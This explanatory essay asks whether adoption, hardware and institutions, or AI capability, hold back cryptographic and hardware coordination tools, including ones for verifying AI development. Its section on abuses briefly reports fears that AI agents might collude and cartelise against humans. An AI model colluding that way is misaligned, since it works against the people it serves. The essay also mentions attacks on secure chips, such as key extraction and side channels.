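# What holds back coordination tools: adoption, hardware and institutions, or AI capability

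## The tools and the claim about what holds them back

Coordination tools are techniques that let parties who distrust each other make binding commitments, compute on private data together, or check each other's conduct. Most come from cryptography, the study of how to protect and authenticate data, and the others depend on specially built chips. The parties may be firms with trade secrets, banks with customer records, or states that want to limit each other's weapons or AI development. Most of the underlying ideas are old. *A Tour of Emerging Cryptographic Technologies* (Garfinkel 2021) dates secret sharing to 1979, secure multi-party computation to 1982 and zero-knowledge proofs to 1985. Fully homomorphic encryption is newer, dating from 2009.

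Coordination tools have been invented faster than they have been adopted. For example, according to Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *Cryptography and Computer Security* (2026), researchers have shown in principle how zero-knowledge proofs could help two countries track each other's tactical nuclear warheads without exposing military secrets, but no formal treaty has adopted the method. One explanation for such gaps is that the tools lack institutions, standards, hardware and money. Another is that they lack a part that only capable AI can supply, or that AI would help people build much faster. Which explanation is right affects where a funder or government should put its effort.

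### Two obstacles to agreement

Two parties who both prefer a deal sometimes fail to make one because a party cannot bind itself. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, define a commitment as tying oneself to a course of action so that backing out is impossible or costly, and call it credible when others believe the party will follow through. They cite a hypothesis that Germany, which feared Russia's growing power, had fewer alternatives to fighting the First World War because Russia could not credibly promise not to expand.

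The other obstacle is information that one side has and will not or cannot share. The seller of a used car knows its condition and the buyer does not. The owner of a good car would gladly tell the truth, but the buyer cannot take her word for it, because the owner of a bad car would say the same thing. So the good car may go unsold. Bargaining breaks down in a similar way. Neither side knows how much the other wants a deal, so each must weigh asking for more against the risk of a refusal, and sometimes their demands are incompatible.

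The two obstacles make each other worse. A firm might disclose a secret if the listener could promise to forget it, but Hammond and colleagues point out that people and organisations cannot reliably forget at will. The usual remedy is a third party whom both sides trust, such as an escrow agent or an inspector. Coordination tools replace some of that trust with mathematics or hardware.

### Commitments: a sealed bid

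A cryptographic commitment is a sealed value that its maker cannot change later and that others cannot read until the maker opens it. It is usually built with a hash function, which turns a message of any length into a string of fixed length. According to the Stanford Emerging Technology Review, a hash is secure if it is extremely hard to find another message with the same hash and infeasible to recover the message from the hash alone.

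Suppose several firms are bidding for a building contract and don't trust any auctioneer to keep early bids secret. One firm wants to bid 740. It picks a long random number, hashes it together with the bid, and publishes the hash. Once every firm has published a hash, they all reveal their bids and random numbers, and anyone can recompute the hashes to check that they match. The firm cannot drop its bid to 700 after seeing its rivals' bids, because it would need to find a random number that gives the new bid the same hash. Without the random numbers, there would be so few plausible bids that a rival could hash every whole number up to 1,000 and look for a match.

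The firms need to trust only the mathematics of the hash function. But the hash commits a firm only to a value, and the firm can still refuse to open its bid, or win and then refuse to build. Binding the firm's conduct requires a penalty. A smart contract, a program that runs on a ledger shared among many computers (a blockchain), can hold a deposit and pay it out on agreed conditions, but those conditions can refer only to information on the ledger. Garfinkel's example is a bet on tomorrow's temperature, which still requires a trusted friend or service to report the temperature. A promise like the one Russia could not make concerns armies and borders, and no deposit on a ledger would cover it.

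### Secure multi-party computation: a total without the figures

Secure multi-party computation (MPC) is a protocol that lets several parties compute a result from their private inputs and learn only the result. For example, three employers might want the total of their salary figures, 120, 200 and 310, without showing them to anyone. They add modulo 1000, which means they keep only the last three digits of each sum. Each employer splits its figure into three shares. The first employer picks 400 and 500 at random, then chooses 220 because 400 + 500 + 220 = 1120, which leaves 120. It sends one share to each of three servers, and the other employers do the same.

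| | Server 1 | Server 2 | Server 3 | Sum modulo 1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First employer | 400 | 500 | 220 | 120 |
| Second employer | 150 | 300 | 750 | 200 |
| Third employer | 600 | 50 | 660 | 310 |
| Column sum modulo 1000 | 150 | 850 | 630 | 630 |

Each server adds up its own column and publishes the sum. The column sums are 150, 850 and 630, which add to 630 modulo 1,000, the true total. The modulus has to be larger than the total, or the answer would lose its leading digit. Server 1 has seen only 400, 150 and 600, which are random numbers that fit any salaries. Comparing or multiplying hidden numbers is harder than adding them because the servers have to exchange messages as they go, but cryptographers have known since the 1980s how to compute any joint function this way. In a round-table in the magazine ACM Queue, the cryptographer Nigel Smart gives a Boston study of wage gaps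 as a simple real case.

The employers must trust the mathematics and trust that the three servers do not all collude. If all three pool their shares, they can read every salary, but two cannot, because the missing share could be any number. Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *Cryptography* (2025) describes a simpler, less secure scheme for private sums, with a warning that it is flawed and only illustrative. Alice adds her wealth to a secret random number and passes the sum to Bob, who adds his own wealth and passes the new sum on. When the sum returns to Alice, she subtracts the random number. If more people join the ring, the two neighbours of any member can learn that member's wealth by comparing the sum the member received with the sum the member passed on.

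MPC does not hide what people can work out from the result. If two of the three employers tell each other their figures, they can subtract both from 630 to get the third. In the basic version, a server can also publish a wrong column sum without anyone noticing. Stronger protocols fix this, and Garfinkel describes some that let outsiders check the computation if the servers have a trustworthy public log.

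### Zero-knowledge proofs: two cups and a bucket

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. Garfinkel explains it with a physical game. Alice wants to convince Bob that two cups hold the same number of balls without telling him the number. She puts a secret number of balls in a bucket and announces how many the bucket will hold after she pours in either cup. Bob picks a cup, she pours it in, and he counts the balls in the bucket. If the cups hold different numbers, her announcement can be right for only one of them, so Bob catches her half the time. They repeat the game with a new secret number in the bucket each time. If Alice is cheating, her chance of going undetected is 1 in 1,024 after ten rounds and about one in a million after twenty. Bob sees only the totals, so he can't tell how many balls came from the cup.

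Digital versions replace the balls with equations, and many drop the back-and-forth, so the prover publishes one proof that anyone can check. Here too, users mostly have to trust the mathematics. One widely used family of short proofs, zk-SNARKs, adds a condition of the form Garfinkel describes. The people who set up the system generate secret data and must destroy it, because anyone who kept it could forge proofs. A newer family avoids this setup, but its proofs are much longer.

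Before a claim can be proved in zero knowledge, somebody must write it as an exact computation, with a rule for deciding whether given evidence is enough. That is easy for "This account holds more than 10,000" but not for "This laboratory is not working on a banned weapon." Garfinkel also points out that absence is harder to prove, with or without zero knowledge. Proving that a forbidden material exists nowhere within a country's borders is much harder than proving that some object exists.

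### Homomorphic encryption: arithmetic on sealed numbers

Homomorphic encryption allows computing on data without decrypting it. A toy version for addition uses the same arithmetic as the salary example. The owner of two figures, 120 and 200, disguises the first by adding a secret key of 555, which gives 675, and the second by adding a key of 333, which gives 533. A stranger adds the disguised figures without learning anything about the originals and gets 1208, or 208 modulo 1000. The owner subtracts both keys, 888 in all, and gets the correct sum, 320. Real schemes are far more complicated, and the fully homomorphic ones can compute any function, though they take a great deal of computing time.

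The natural use of homomorphic encryption is outsourcing computation. According to 3MI Labs' *COED Technologies*, a lecture on computing on encrypted data, a small company that hands its data to a cloud provider must trust the provider to compute honestly and not to look at the data. Homomorphic encryption prevents the provider from seeing the data, but the company must still trust it to compute honestly unless the provider adds a proof of correct computation. This confidentiality also interests privacy regulators. *Practical applications of advanced cryptography*, from the French data protection authority CNIL, lists homomorphic encryption and MPC among the techniques that help organisations meet the confidentiality principle of European data protection law.

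Whoever holds the key can decrypt the inputs as well as the result, so two rivals who encrypt their data under one key have to decide who keeps it. They could split the key among several holders, but that again raises the risk of collusion.

### Trusted execution environments and the chain behind attestation

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a protected part of a chip meant to stop anyone, even the machine's owner, from reading or altering the code and data inside it. The parties send in encrypted data, the code they have agreed on runs inside, and only the agreed output leaves. Because the chip works on decrypted data inside the TEE, it can run much larger programs than are practical with MPC or homomorphic encryption.

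A party on the other side of the world needs some reason to believe that the right code is running. Attestation, a signed statement from a chip saying which code it is running, is meant to provide it:

1. The chip maker puts a secret signing key into each chip and issues a certificate for the matching public key.
2. When the code loads, the chip computes its hash.
3. The distant party sends a fresh random number, and the chip signs the hash together with that number, so that nobody can replay an old answer.
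4. The distant party checks the signature against the maker's certificate and compares the hash with that of the code it has itself read and compiled.

The result can be trusted only if the maker kept no copies of the keys and certified no fake chips, nobody has extracted the key from the silicon, and somebody has read the code. On the last condition, Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues (2025), in *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference*, observe that full attestation requires sharing all the deployed code, often including proprietary libraries and models, which in practice restricts it to open ones. They add that the TEEs on the H100 and H200, two widely used AI chips, did not guarantee that data in memory stayed confidential or that the chip kept no trace of earlier data. Attackers can also read secrets from side channels, such as the time a computation takes. For AI chips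 whose built-in protection falls short, engineers have proposed attaching monitoring equipment, called off-chip devices, to the chips or their cables.

In the ACM Queue discussion, Smart contrasts TEEs with MPC, whose security depends on mathematics rather than hardware. A TEE requires trust in a chip maker, which is under some country's jurisdiction and which two rival governments may not regard as neutral. Attestation also covers only the chip that produced it, so it gives no information about chips in another building.

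### True inputs

None of these tools shows that an input was true. If the first employer enters 90 instead of 120, the servers will compute a total of 600 and every check will pass. A zero-knowledge proof about a bank balance is only as reliable as the bank's records, and a TEE will run correct code on invented data.

The Stanford Emerging Technology Review describes an industry scheme for photographs in which a verified camera captures the image and a zero-knowledge proof shows that it then went through only permitted edits. This removes the need to trust the editing software, but a photographer can still stage the scene. A sensor, an inspector or a judge still has to connect the mathematics to the world. Making that connection is much of the difficulty in verification, which means checking that a party keeps to an agreement. This is a reason to heed the advice of Britain's National Cyber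 Security Centre, which Schneier (2025) singles out for praise in *NCSC Guidance on "Advanced Cryptography"*, to begin with a clear statement of the problem rather than with a technique that needs a use.

### The claim and the opposing view

The claim has two parts:

- (a) AI capability is not the bottleneck for these tools.
- (b) Therefore the order in which AI capabilities arrive matters less than investment in deployment.

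In favour of (a), no step of the sealed bid or the salary sum needs advanced AI, and the missing pieces look mundane. Stanford Emerging Technology Review says that wide deployment depends on costs, regulation, ease of use and the confidence of people who find the mathematics counterintuitive. It adds that companies that make money from their customers' data would have to pay for protections that benefit the customers. Joshua Baron, who ran research programmes at the American defence research agency DARPA, says in the ACM Queue discussion that MPC works and that the barriers are basically legal and regulatory. Hammond and colleagues argue on theoretical grounds that bargaining failures come from strategic incentives rather than a lack of capability, so general advances in AI may not fix them by default. If (a) is right, a better model next year would change little, but an accepted standard,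 a certified chip or a funded pilot might change a lot.

The opposing view starts from the limits set out above. Cryptography handles clean numbers and exactly stated claims, but important agreements often depend on emails, laboratory notes and logs, and on questions that nobody can write as an equation. A capable model can read such material, and Shumailov and colleagues propose using one as the trusted third party. In their simplest case, two people want to know which of them is richer. They agree on a model, a prompt, the permitted inputs (two whole numbers) and the permitted outputs ("first" or "second"), and the model runs in a sealed environment that retains nothing. Cryptography already solves this problem, but the same arrangement would also work on unstructured questions, where cryptography is infeasible.

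*Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech*, by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, applies the idea to verification. An AI auditor reads all of one organisation's data and answers only the questions both sides have agreed on, and then the host deletes the data. Such an auditor would address both obstacles at once, since software can be made to retain nothing it has read. A related design, the NDAI zone, is a TEE in which AI agents negotiate and which deletes everything they disclose unless they reach a deal. In a text written mostly in 2017, Garfinkel already thought that minimally intrusive verification would need "extremely significant advancements in artificial intelligence" as well as cheaper private computation, and AI models have advanced a long way since then.

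AI might also matter for tools that don't contain a model. If it writes the code, searches for flaws and helps design the chips, it shortens the lead time, which runs from the start of work on a tool to its use at the needed scale. On this view, the order in which AI capabilities arrive matters a good deal. A world that gets models able to secure software before models able to break it would have better tools, and have them sooner, than a world where the order is reversed.

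Each side accepts part of the other's argument. Forethought expects trouble with legal recognition and says that confidential monitoring may need large upfront investment. Shumailov and colleagues concede that their guarantees are heuristic and weaker than cryptographic proofs. The two sides still disagree about which obstacle, if removed, would bring the tools into use sooner.

Even if (a) is true, (b) also requires that money can reduce the other obstacles. A government that does not want inspectors, for example, will not change its mind because a foundation has funded a pilot. Part (b) could still hold for a tool where (a) fails, if the AI it needs is about to arrive anyway and the hardware is ten years away.

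### What counts as a bottleneck, and what evidence can show

A bottleneck here means the input whose earlier arrival would bring a tool into use sooner, with the timing of the other inputs unchanged. Suppose an agreement needs a certified monitoring chip, due in 2031, and a model that can interpret the chip's logs, due in 2028. The chip is the bottleneck, because getting it in 2030 would bring the agreement forward by a year, while getting the model in 2027 would make no difference. The bottleneck can differ between tools and between uses of the same tool. For example, a salary survey among friendly employers and an arms treaty may both rely on MPC but have entirely different bottlenecks.

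"Stay as they are" means that the money, staff and political will behind the other inputs stay fixed. Holding the inputs themselves fixed would rule out the opposing view in advance. If the same engineers with the same budget finish the chip two years early because an AI model helped them, the time saved counts as a gain from AI.

The question is counterfactual, and most evidence bears on it only indirectly. Theory can identify the conditions under which earlier AI would change the date, but not which of them hold. Measurements of cost and security show whether a tool is usable for a given task today. A protocol that is a thousand times too slow has a technical problem, but ordinary engineering may solve it as well as AI would.

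Deployment records are the strongest evidence for (a), but they cover only the uses that people attempted. A working system without AI shows that its particular use did not need AI, but the uses nobody attempted may be the ones that needed AI capable of interpreting messy evidence. Interviews with adopters help to fill that gap, but people report the obstacle that stopped them. If a legal department stopped a project, nobody found out whether its technology would have worked.

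Expert estimates of lead times let us compare the slowest piece of hardware directly with the expected arrival of AI, but they are guesses that depend on how much help from AI the experts assumed. Experiments come closest to the definition when they replace a weaker model with a stronger one and change nothing else. If the stronger model makes possible a deal or a check that the weaker one could not, capability was a constraint in that setting. However, players in a laboratory, unlike real rivals, have usually agreed beforehand to take part and accept the result.

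## The argument in theory: when AI progress would and would not matter

Most coordination tools need several things at once. Two governments that want to monitor each other's data centres, for example, need AI that can interpret the records, monitoring equipment on the chips, and a treaty that gives somebody the right to inspect. They cannot begin until the last of these is ready. This suggests a simple model of when a tool comes into use:

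T = max(C, H, I)

A coordination tool's date of first use, T, is the latest of three dates. C is when AI becomes good enough for the task, H is when engineers finish building and installing the hardware, and I is when the institutions (laws, standards and the consent of the parties) are ready. For a tool that needs no AI, such as the sealed bid, C has already passed.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrative, not estimates. Years are counted from the day hardware work would begin under present plans. The hardware takes three years of research and four of installation, so H = 7. AI is good enough in year 2, and the institutions are ready in year 5. In year 6, a developer reaches a dangerous AI capability that the agreement was meant to control. The tool has to wait for the hardware, so it arrives in year 7, one year after it was needed.

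| Change | C | H | I | Tool in use | Before year 6? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 7 | 5 | 7 | No |
| AI is good enough a year sooner | 1 | 7 | 5 | 7 | No |
| Hardware work starts two years sooner | 2 | 5 | 5 | 5 | Yes |
| AI halves the research time | 2 | 5.5 | 5 | 5.5 | Yes |
| Earlier start and halved research time | 2 | 3.5 | 5 | 5 | Yes |

Bringing C forward changes nothing, even if perfect AI arrives on the first day. Part (a) of the claim describes this situation. Starting the hardware earlier helps, but only until the institutions become the last input to be ready. The result is year 5 whether the hardware starts two or three years sooner.

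AI progress can matter even when something other than AI is holding up a coordination tool. Suppose the AI that reads the records is ready five years before the hardware, so it isn't delaying the tool. AI that helps engineers design the hardware could still cut the research from three years to a year and a half, and the tool would then be ready six months before the deadline.

That help must arrive within the first year of research to beat the deadline, because help that arrives *a* years into the research gives H = 5.5 + *a*/2. If it arrives in year 2, for example, it halves only the one remaining year of research, which saves six months, and the hardware is ready in year 6.5. AI would probably do less to shorten the four years of installation, which are spent manufacturing, shipping and fitting equipment in buildings.

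It is uncertain whether AI could halve the research. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked results and on open-ended ones. In their first tests of AI agents on open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the agents' papers. Designing monitoring hardware involves both kinds of task. Software can check whether a circuit meets its specification, but working out how a hostile government might attack it is open-ended.

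### Uncertain and connected dates

Nobody knows the three dates in advance. C is especially hard to predict for verification, because the other side may be trying to deceive the AI. Forethought notes that an institution that manipulates the data it hands over is substantially harder to check than an honest one, and that confidential monitoring has to work even when the institution manipulates its data.

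Suppose, then, that AI has a 75% chance of being good enough in year 2 and a 25% chance of taking until year 9. The average date of use is now year 7.5. Getting AI a year sooner in either case brings the average forward by three months, while getting the hardware a year sooner brings it forward by nine. A small speedup in one input brings the average forward by the time saved multiplied by the probability that this input comes last. So someone who thinks (a) is probably true should still put some value on faster AI.

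The dates also depend on each other. Forethought suggests that legislators may be more willing to give oversight bodies new access to data once the technology has proved highly reliable. If so, I equals C plus the time it takes to legislate. Suppose a tool needs no new hardware, its AI is ready in year 2, and legislation takes three years from then, so the tool comes into use in year 5. If the AI had been ready a year earlier, the tool would have come into use a year earlier too. An observer in year 4 would miss this, because they would see finished software and a slow parliament and conclude that AI was never the constraint. Evidence about what is holding a tool up today can therefore understate the benefit that earlier AI would have brought.

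### A loss that better AI may not remove

The model's assumption that a tool works once all its parts are ready is only partly true for bargaining. Forethought proposes a neutral AI mediator that hears each side in confidence and searches for a deal, but concedes that a party will sometimes do better by misrepresenting its position to the mediator. A commenter on the LessWrong version of the proposal, *Defense-favoured coordination design sketches*, names the central result behind this concession, the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem.

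The theorem applies when a buyer and a seller each know privately what an object is worth to them, and either might value it more. It shows that no voluntary procedure can complete every trade that would benefit both, unless an outsider subsidises it. In the standard example, each value is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 100. The best possible procedure completes a trade only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least 25, which loses about 16 per cent of the possible gains. A cleverer mediator would not do better, because the limit comes from what the parties are willing to reveal.

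The participants in the discussion look for ways around the theorem. It assumes perfectly rational players, and real ones may be unable to work out the best lie. Reputation might discourage lying when the same parties meet again, and negotiating over more issues at once might reduce the loss. None of the participants proves that these remedies work.

An AI mediator could also check private information instead of asking for it. If it could read a seller's maintenance records, it would not need the seller's word about a machine's condition, so AI capability would matter again here. But this approach would not reveal how badly a government wants a deal, because the government would never hand over a record of that, even if one existed.

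### Why the second part of the claim does not follow from the first

Suppose (a) is true and AI is ready long before anything else. Part (b) says that the order in which AI capabilities arrive therefore matters less than investment in deployment. This does not follow, because the order also fixes the deadline. If D is the date of the dangerous capability, the margin of safety is

D − max(C, H, I)

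In the example, the margin is 6 − 7, or minus one year. If the dangerous capability came in year 8 instead, the margin would be plus one year, with no change to the tool. Delaying the danger by a year adds as much to the margin as getting the hardware a year sooner. A funder can use part (a) to decide which of the tool's inputs to speed up, but part (a) has no bearing on D.

Some dangerous capabilities also weaken the tools. Suppose the early start has put the hardware on course for year 5, but in year 4 an attacker uses AI to find a way to extract the signing keys from the chips. If redesigning and replacing the chips adds two years, the tool arrives in year 7 and misses the deadline. With the same AI during the research phase, the designers could have removed the flaw before installation. AI systems have become much better at hacking, so this possibility is worth taking seriously.

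Some tools are more exposed to an attacker's AI than others. If a salary is split into random shares, no AI, however capable, can recover it from one share. But the servers that hold the shares run ordinary software, and an attacker's AI might break into all of them and combine the shares.

Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), by Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt, is mainly about why the order in which AI capabilities arrive matters. They argue that when AI is advancing fast, even a small speed-up can bring a risk-reducing capability into use before the risky one it is meant to counter. They think it may be possible to speed up the most obviously profitable applications by only weeks or months, but those the market neglects by many months or even years.

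A small speed-up puts the tool ahead of the danger only if the two dates are close. In the example, the tool is a year late, so speeding it up by three months would achieve nothing. If the danger is equally likely to come at any time between years 2 and 12, a tool due in year 7 has an even chance of arriving first. Speeding it up by six months raises the chance to 55 per cent, and by two years to 70. A gain of five percentage points may well be worthwhile when the danger is grave, but it is much less than the phrase "flip the order" implies.

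A defender of (b) could answer that it is easier to change deployment than to change when the danger arrives. In *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security*, Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt (2025) similarly argue that anyone can speed up a useful application alone, whereas slowing down a risky one means holding back everyone who might build it. If a funder discourages one developer, another may step in.

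This is a good reason to prefer speeding up the tools to delaying the danger. But order still matters, because the purpose of speeding up the tools is to have them before the danger arrives. Forethought's *The first type of transformative AI?* (2025) treats the sequence of AI-driven changes as something people can influence, partly by speeding up the adoption of some technologies and slowing that of others. On this view, deployment is one way to change the order, so a funder does not have to choose between the two.

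### Long lead times as a reason to start now

A better argument for early investment does not depend on (a). Nobody can predict with confidence the order in which AI capabilities will arrive, but a job expected to take seven years will probably take about that long. It is therefore sensible to start the slow work now, whatever the order turns out to be.

In the example, the early start helps if the danger comes between years 5 and 7. If the danger comes in year 4, both schedules are too late, and if it comes in year 8, both are in time. So the investment helps under a range of possible orders of events, though not all, and the funder does not have to know which one will occur.

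Forethought argues for starting early on AI arbitration because people will need time to trust such a system and courts may need time to recognise its decisions. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, thinks commercially available TEEs are probably enough to start checking claims about AI of low or medium sensitivity, but he does not think they would withstand a determined attack by the United States or China. A more robust system would take a few years of research, engineering and policymaking, so he wants serious work to begin now. The Oxford Martin School's *Verification for International AI Governance*, on which he builds, similarly separates agreements that existing hardware could verify from those that need major investment first.

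The case for investing also requires that money can make the technology arrive sooner, and there is some reason to think it can for hardware. Cankaya's *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* describes the field of AI verification as tiny and short of talent and funding. IFP's *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification* calls for a dedicated, publicly backed research programme modelled on DARPA. Both come from people who want this technology to exist, so it is unsurprising that they think more money would help. Still, extra money could plausibly save years in a field with so few researchers and so little funding.

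Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt acknowledge an objection to starting now, which is that automation could soon make an early investment trivially easy to replicate, and new AI systems could make it obsolete. Their answer is to choose areas that the market neglects, or work that AI will be slow to take over because it depends on people or slow experiments.

Suppose that from year 2 AI can do all the research for the hardware in six months, and that installation then takes four years. A government that waits until year 2 to start has its hardware in year 6.5. A government that starts in year 0 with human engineers has one year of research left in year 2. The AI finishes that in two months, so the hardware is ready shortly after year 6, four months sooner than if the government had waited. If the government had instead spent the two years of salaries on factory capacity and trained installers, and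 so cut installation to three years, it could have waited for the AI and still had the hardware in year 5.5.

The lead-time argument therefore becomes a case for early spending on the parts that AI will not speed up much, such as manufacturing, certification and negotiation. Identifying those parts requires a forecast of what AI will be able to do and when, so the order in which AI capabilities arrive still affects where the money should go.

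### Who argues what

No published work seems to defend both parts of the claim. Some authors come close to (a) for a particular tool or purpose. One of the most direct statements, in ACM Queue, is that MPC works and that the barriers are legal and regulatory, but it concerns a single technique.

AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* goes further for one kind of agreement. It argues that an international slowdown of AI development need not wait for years of research. Those who disagree say that no country would accept monitoring that might leak its secrets, and that current privacy-preserving equipment would not stop a determined state, which could, for example, extract keys from the chips or use lasers to flip bits in them. AI Frontiers replies that none of this equipment is necessary. With enough political will, American and Chinese inspectors could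 work inside each other's AI companies, with broad physical access and permission to read messages, work logs, code and records of computer use.

In the model's terms, the proposal removes C and H and leaves only I. This supports the idea that a slowdown does not depend on better AI. It does not support spending on coordination tools, since the proposal replaces them with people. The proposal also makes I harder to reach, because a government has to let foreign inspectors see secrets that they cannot then forget. According to Harack, the main advantage of code over human inspectors is that both sides can check that the code keeps and sends nothing beyond what the task requires.

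The nuclear test-ban talks of the early 1960s show how political and technical obstacles can be connected. As an article in War on the Rocks recounts, seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so the two sides argued over inspections. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three a year, and the United States asked for seven. Both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty a government would tolerate, and neither came from a technical expert. The 1963 treaty did not cover underground tests.

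The article rightly uses the episode to stress the political side. But the governments had to make that judgement because the instruments left some doubt. Better seismology would have reduced the doubt, and Washington might then have accepted fewer inspections. In such cases a technical advance can bring I forward as well.

Kapoor and colleagues make the most general case that institutions are the main constraint. They expect the pace at which AI transforms society to depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on progress in AI capabilities. In medicine, for example, AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials would still take years. They are writing about AI's effects in general, not about coordination tools, and they do not argue that AI capability is unimportant. They also regard finding the bottleneck as only the start of the analysis, and next ask whether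 drug testing itself can become faster, perhaps through computer simulation. For a coordination tool, the equivalent question is whether AI could shorten certification or the drafting of standards.

*Scaling Trust* (2026), the thesis for a programme at Britain's public research funder, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), gives a different argument for separating coordination from AI capability. To make deals on people's behalf, AI agents must be faithful to their users' preferences, capable enough for the task, and able to deal safely with agents that have other goals. ARIA leaves the first two problems to industry and believes it can make progress on the third "even with 'stupid' and 'misaligned' agents".

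This is convincing as a claim about where research can begin, because a sealed bid stays sealed even if the agent that made it is foolish. But ARIA does not claim that capability is irrelevant to the result, and much of its plan depends on capable AI. ARIA observes that sharing health data privately now takes a custom legal agreement and specialist cryptographic tools, which a large drug company can afford but a small clinic cannot. It hopes that agents will set up such an exchange in seconds. It describes a range of AI systems, from an assistant that advises a human to a researcher that invents new cryptographic methods, and the more ambitious of these need very capable AI. ARIA also plans to send engineers to partner organisations and to help new companies find investors and customers. The programme therefore works on both capability and adoption, and ARIA supports neither extreme.

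Forethought's position is also mixed. *AI Tools for Existential Security* lists four ways to speed up a useful application: collecting better training data, building software around existing models, directing computing power to the task, and removing barriers unrelated to AI. Forethought says these barriers will be the main bottleneck for some applications. Remedies include building better interfaces, establishing a trusted brand, and preparing institutions to adopt the tool.

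Forethought's 2026 sketches of coordination technology are more specific. They order six tools roughly by how achievable they are with present technology, and confidential monitoring comes last. Forethought expects the technology, adoption and money for this tool all to come slowly. It finds monitoring technically difficult because the most useful versions need very high reliability, and says that the security needed for high-stakes automated negotiation does not exist yet. It also expects diplomats to adopt coordination tools more slowly than businesses will. Forethought thinks commercial incentives should be enough to fund faster meetings and cheaper arbitration, but that confidential monitoring will need charitable or public money because its initial costs are high and its benefits are spread widely.

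### Faster tools for cartels and coup plotters

The same tools can also help people coordinate against everyone else, which challenges the assumption so far that earlier is better. Forethought's examples include price-fixing, crime rings, coup plots and AI companies colluding against the public. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt add that commitment tools could start a race to extort opponents with credible threats, or bind humanity to choices it has not thought through. ARIA worries that agents with cryptographic skills might "collude and cartelise against humans". A participant in the LessWrong discussion raises a problem that doesn't depend on malicious users. If most of the tools run on the same AI model, any bias in that model will favour the same positions in every negotiation.

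Forethought gives three replies. First, the benefits are very large, and they include helping the rest of society organise against cartels and plotters. Second, somebody will almost certainly build these tools anyway, so people who care about the risks should get involved early and influence which versions spread. Third, some applications, such as group facilitation done in the open, leave little room for abuse. Forethought still calls the overall balance of benefits and risks an open question and asks for more analysis.

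The first part of this reply depends on the public being able to use the tools about as soon as the plotters can. The second part supports shaping the tools more than speeding them up, because if they are coming anyway, speeding them up brings the abuses forward along with the benefits. The third part helps least with monitoring a rival's secret projects, where help is most needed, because that work requires confidentiality and the safest applications are the transparent ones.

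The timing model gives a reason to doubt that it will. Four firms that want to fix prices don't need a treaty, certified equipment or an act of parliament. If ordinary commercial hardware is good enough for them, they can start as soon as the AI is ready, which is year 2 in the example. The two governments have to wait until year 7. Getting AI a year sooner would let the cartel start in year 1 but would not help the governments. Starting the hardware work two years sooner would let the governments begin in year 5 but would not help the cartel. Money for treaty bodies and inspectors would not help the cartel, and would help the governments only once hardware was no longer the last input to arrive.

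This is a reason to spend on hardware and institutions before AI capability. Recommendation (b) is similar, but the argument here depends on who benefits first as well as on what the bottleneck is. The advantage may not last for hardware, because equipment that protects secrets even from a hostile government would also protect a cartel's secrets from the police once it became cheap enough for the cartel to buy.

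## Tests of cost and security

Engineers can measure a coordination tool's running cost and its resistance to attack, which both affect whether the tool is ready. Running costs have fallen enormously, and until recently AI seems to have had little to do with it. The security of TEEs is a bigger problem, and AI matters more to it because AI models have become good at breaking into computer systems.

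### Secure multi-party computation at Meta

Meta began looking into MPC in 2018 to work out with advertisers how often ads led to sales, without either side showing the other its customer records. Sanjay Saravanan, who works on private computation at Meta, told ACM Queue that the first trial took seven or eight hours to process about 10,000 rows of data. By 2023, a two-party computation processed a million rows in two minutes for about a dollar, more than 20,000 times as many rows per minute.

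Harder tasks took more time and money. A calculation across several advertising platforms, to count how many people had seen an ad, took four minutes and cost about $15 for a million rows. Another, designed to work across different web browsers, took 50 to 60 minutes, compared with 100 to 200 minutes a year earlier. The team behind Google's Chrome browser asked whether the cross-browser calculation could handle 10 billion rows. If the time grew in proportion to the number of rows, the same machines would need about a year. Saravanan said that Meta still had to demonstrate MPC at that scale.

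The amount of work MPC takes depends on the size of the circuit, which is the computation written out as a fixed list of additions and multiplications. The additions in the salary example needed no messages between the servers, but multiplications require them. Suppose three servers hold shares of two secret numbers, x = x₁ + x₂ + x₃ and y = y₁ + y₂ + y₃. The product xy is the sum of nine smaller products. Server 1 can compute x₁y₁ alone, but x₁y₂ combines server 1's share of x with server 2's share of y, and neither server may reveal its share to the other. Six of the nine products combine shares from different servers, so the servers have to exchange disguised messages for every multiplication in the circuit.

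Some multiplications also have to wait for the results of others. If a message and its reply take 50 milliseconds, a chain of 1,000 dependent multiplications takes at least 50 seconds, however fast the servers are.

A circuit usually involves more work than an ordinary program for the same task because it can't skip steps that turn out to be unnecessary. If the servers skipped a step, they would reveal something about the secret data. A better method can offset much of the extra work. Suppose two firms want to find the customers who appear on both of their lists, each a million names long. Comparing every possible pair takes a trillion comparisons. If each firm first sorts its own list, the servers only have to merge the two lists and check adjacent names for matches, which takes fewer than 30 million comparisons.

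### Proving which model gave an answer

Zero-knowledge proofs can show that an AI company ran the model it claimed to run. The company publishes a commitment to the model's weights (the numbers set during training) and then proves that a given answer came from those weights. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) suggests that such proofs could help check whether developers comply with limits on the pace of AI development.

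In *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) measured six proof systems. With one of them, zkLLM (2024), proving one layer of a model with seven billion weights took 249 to 341 times as long as running that layer. The overhead is far greater for proofs about training. With another system, proving one step of low-rank fine-tuning, which adapts a model by training a small added part, took 5,000 to 11,100 times as long as the step itself.

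Proving is slow partly because it uses large numbers. AI chips work fastest on numbers of 8 or 16 bits, but many proof systems use numbers of about 256 bits. To multiply two of these, a chip that handles 32 bits at a time has to split each into eight pieces and multiply every piece of one by every piece of the other, which takes 64 multiplications instead of one. The prover must also account for every intermediate value in the computation. For a single fine-tuning step, these values and the work on them take up 2.9 terabytes of memory in total, and the job fits on an 80-gigabyte chip only because the prover handles one layer at a time.

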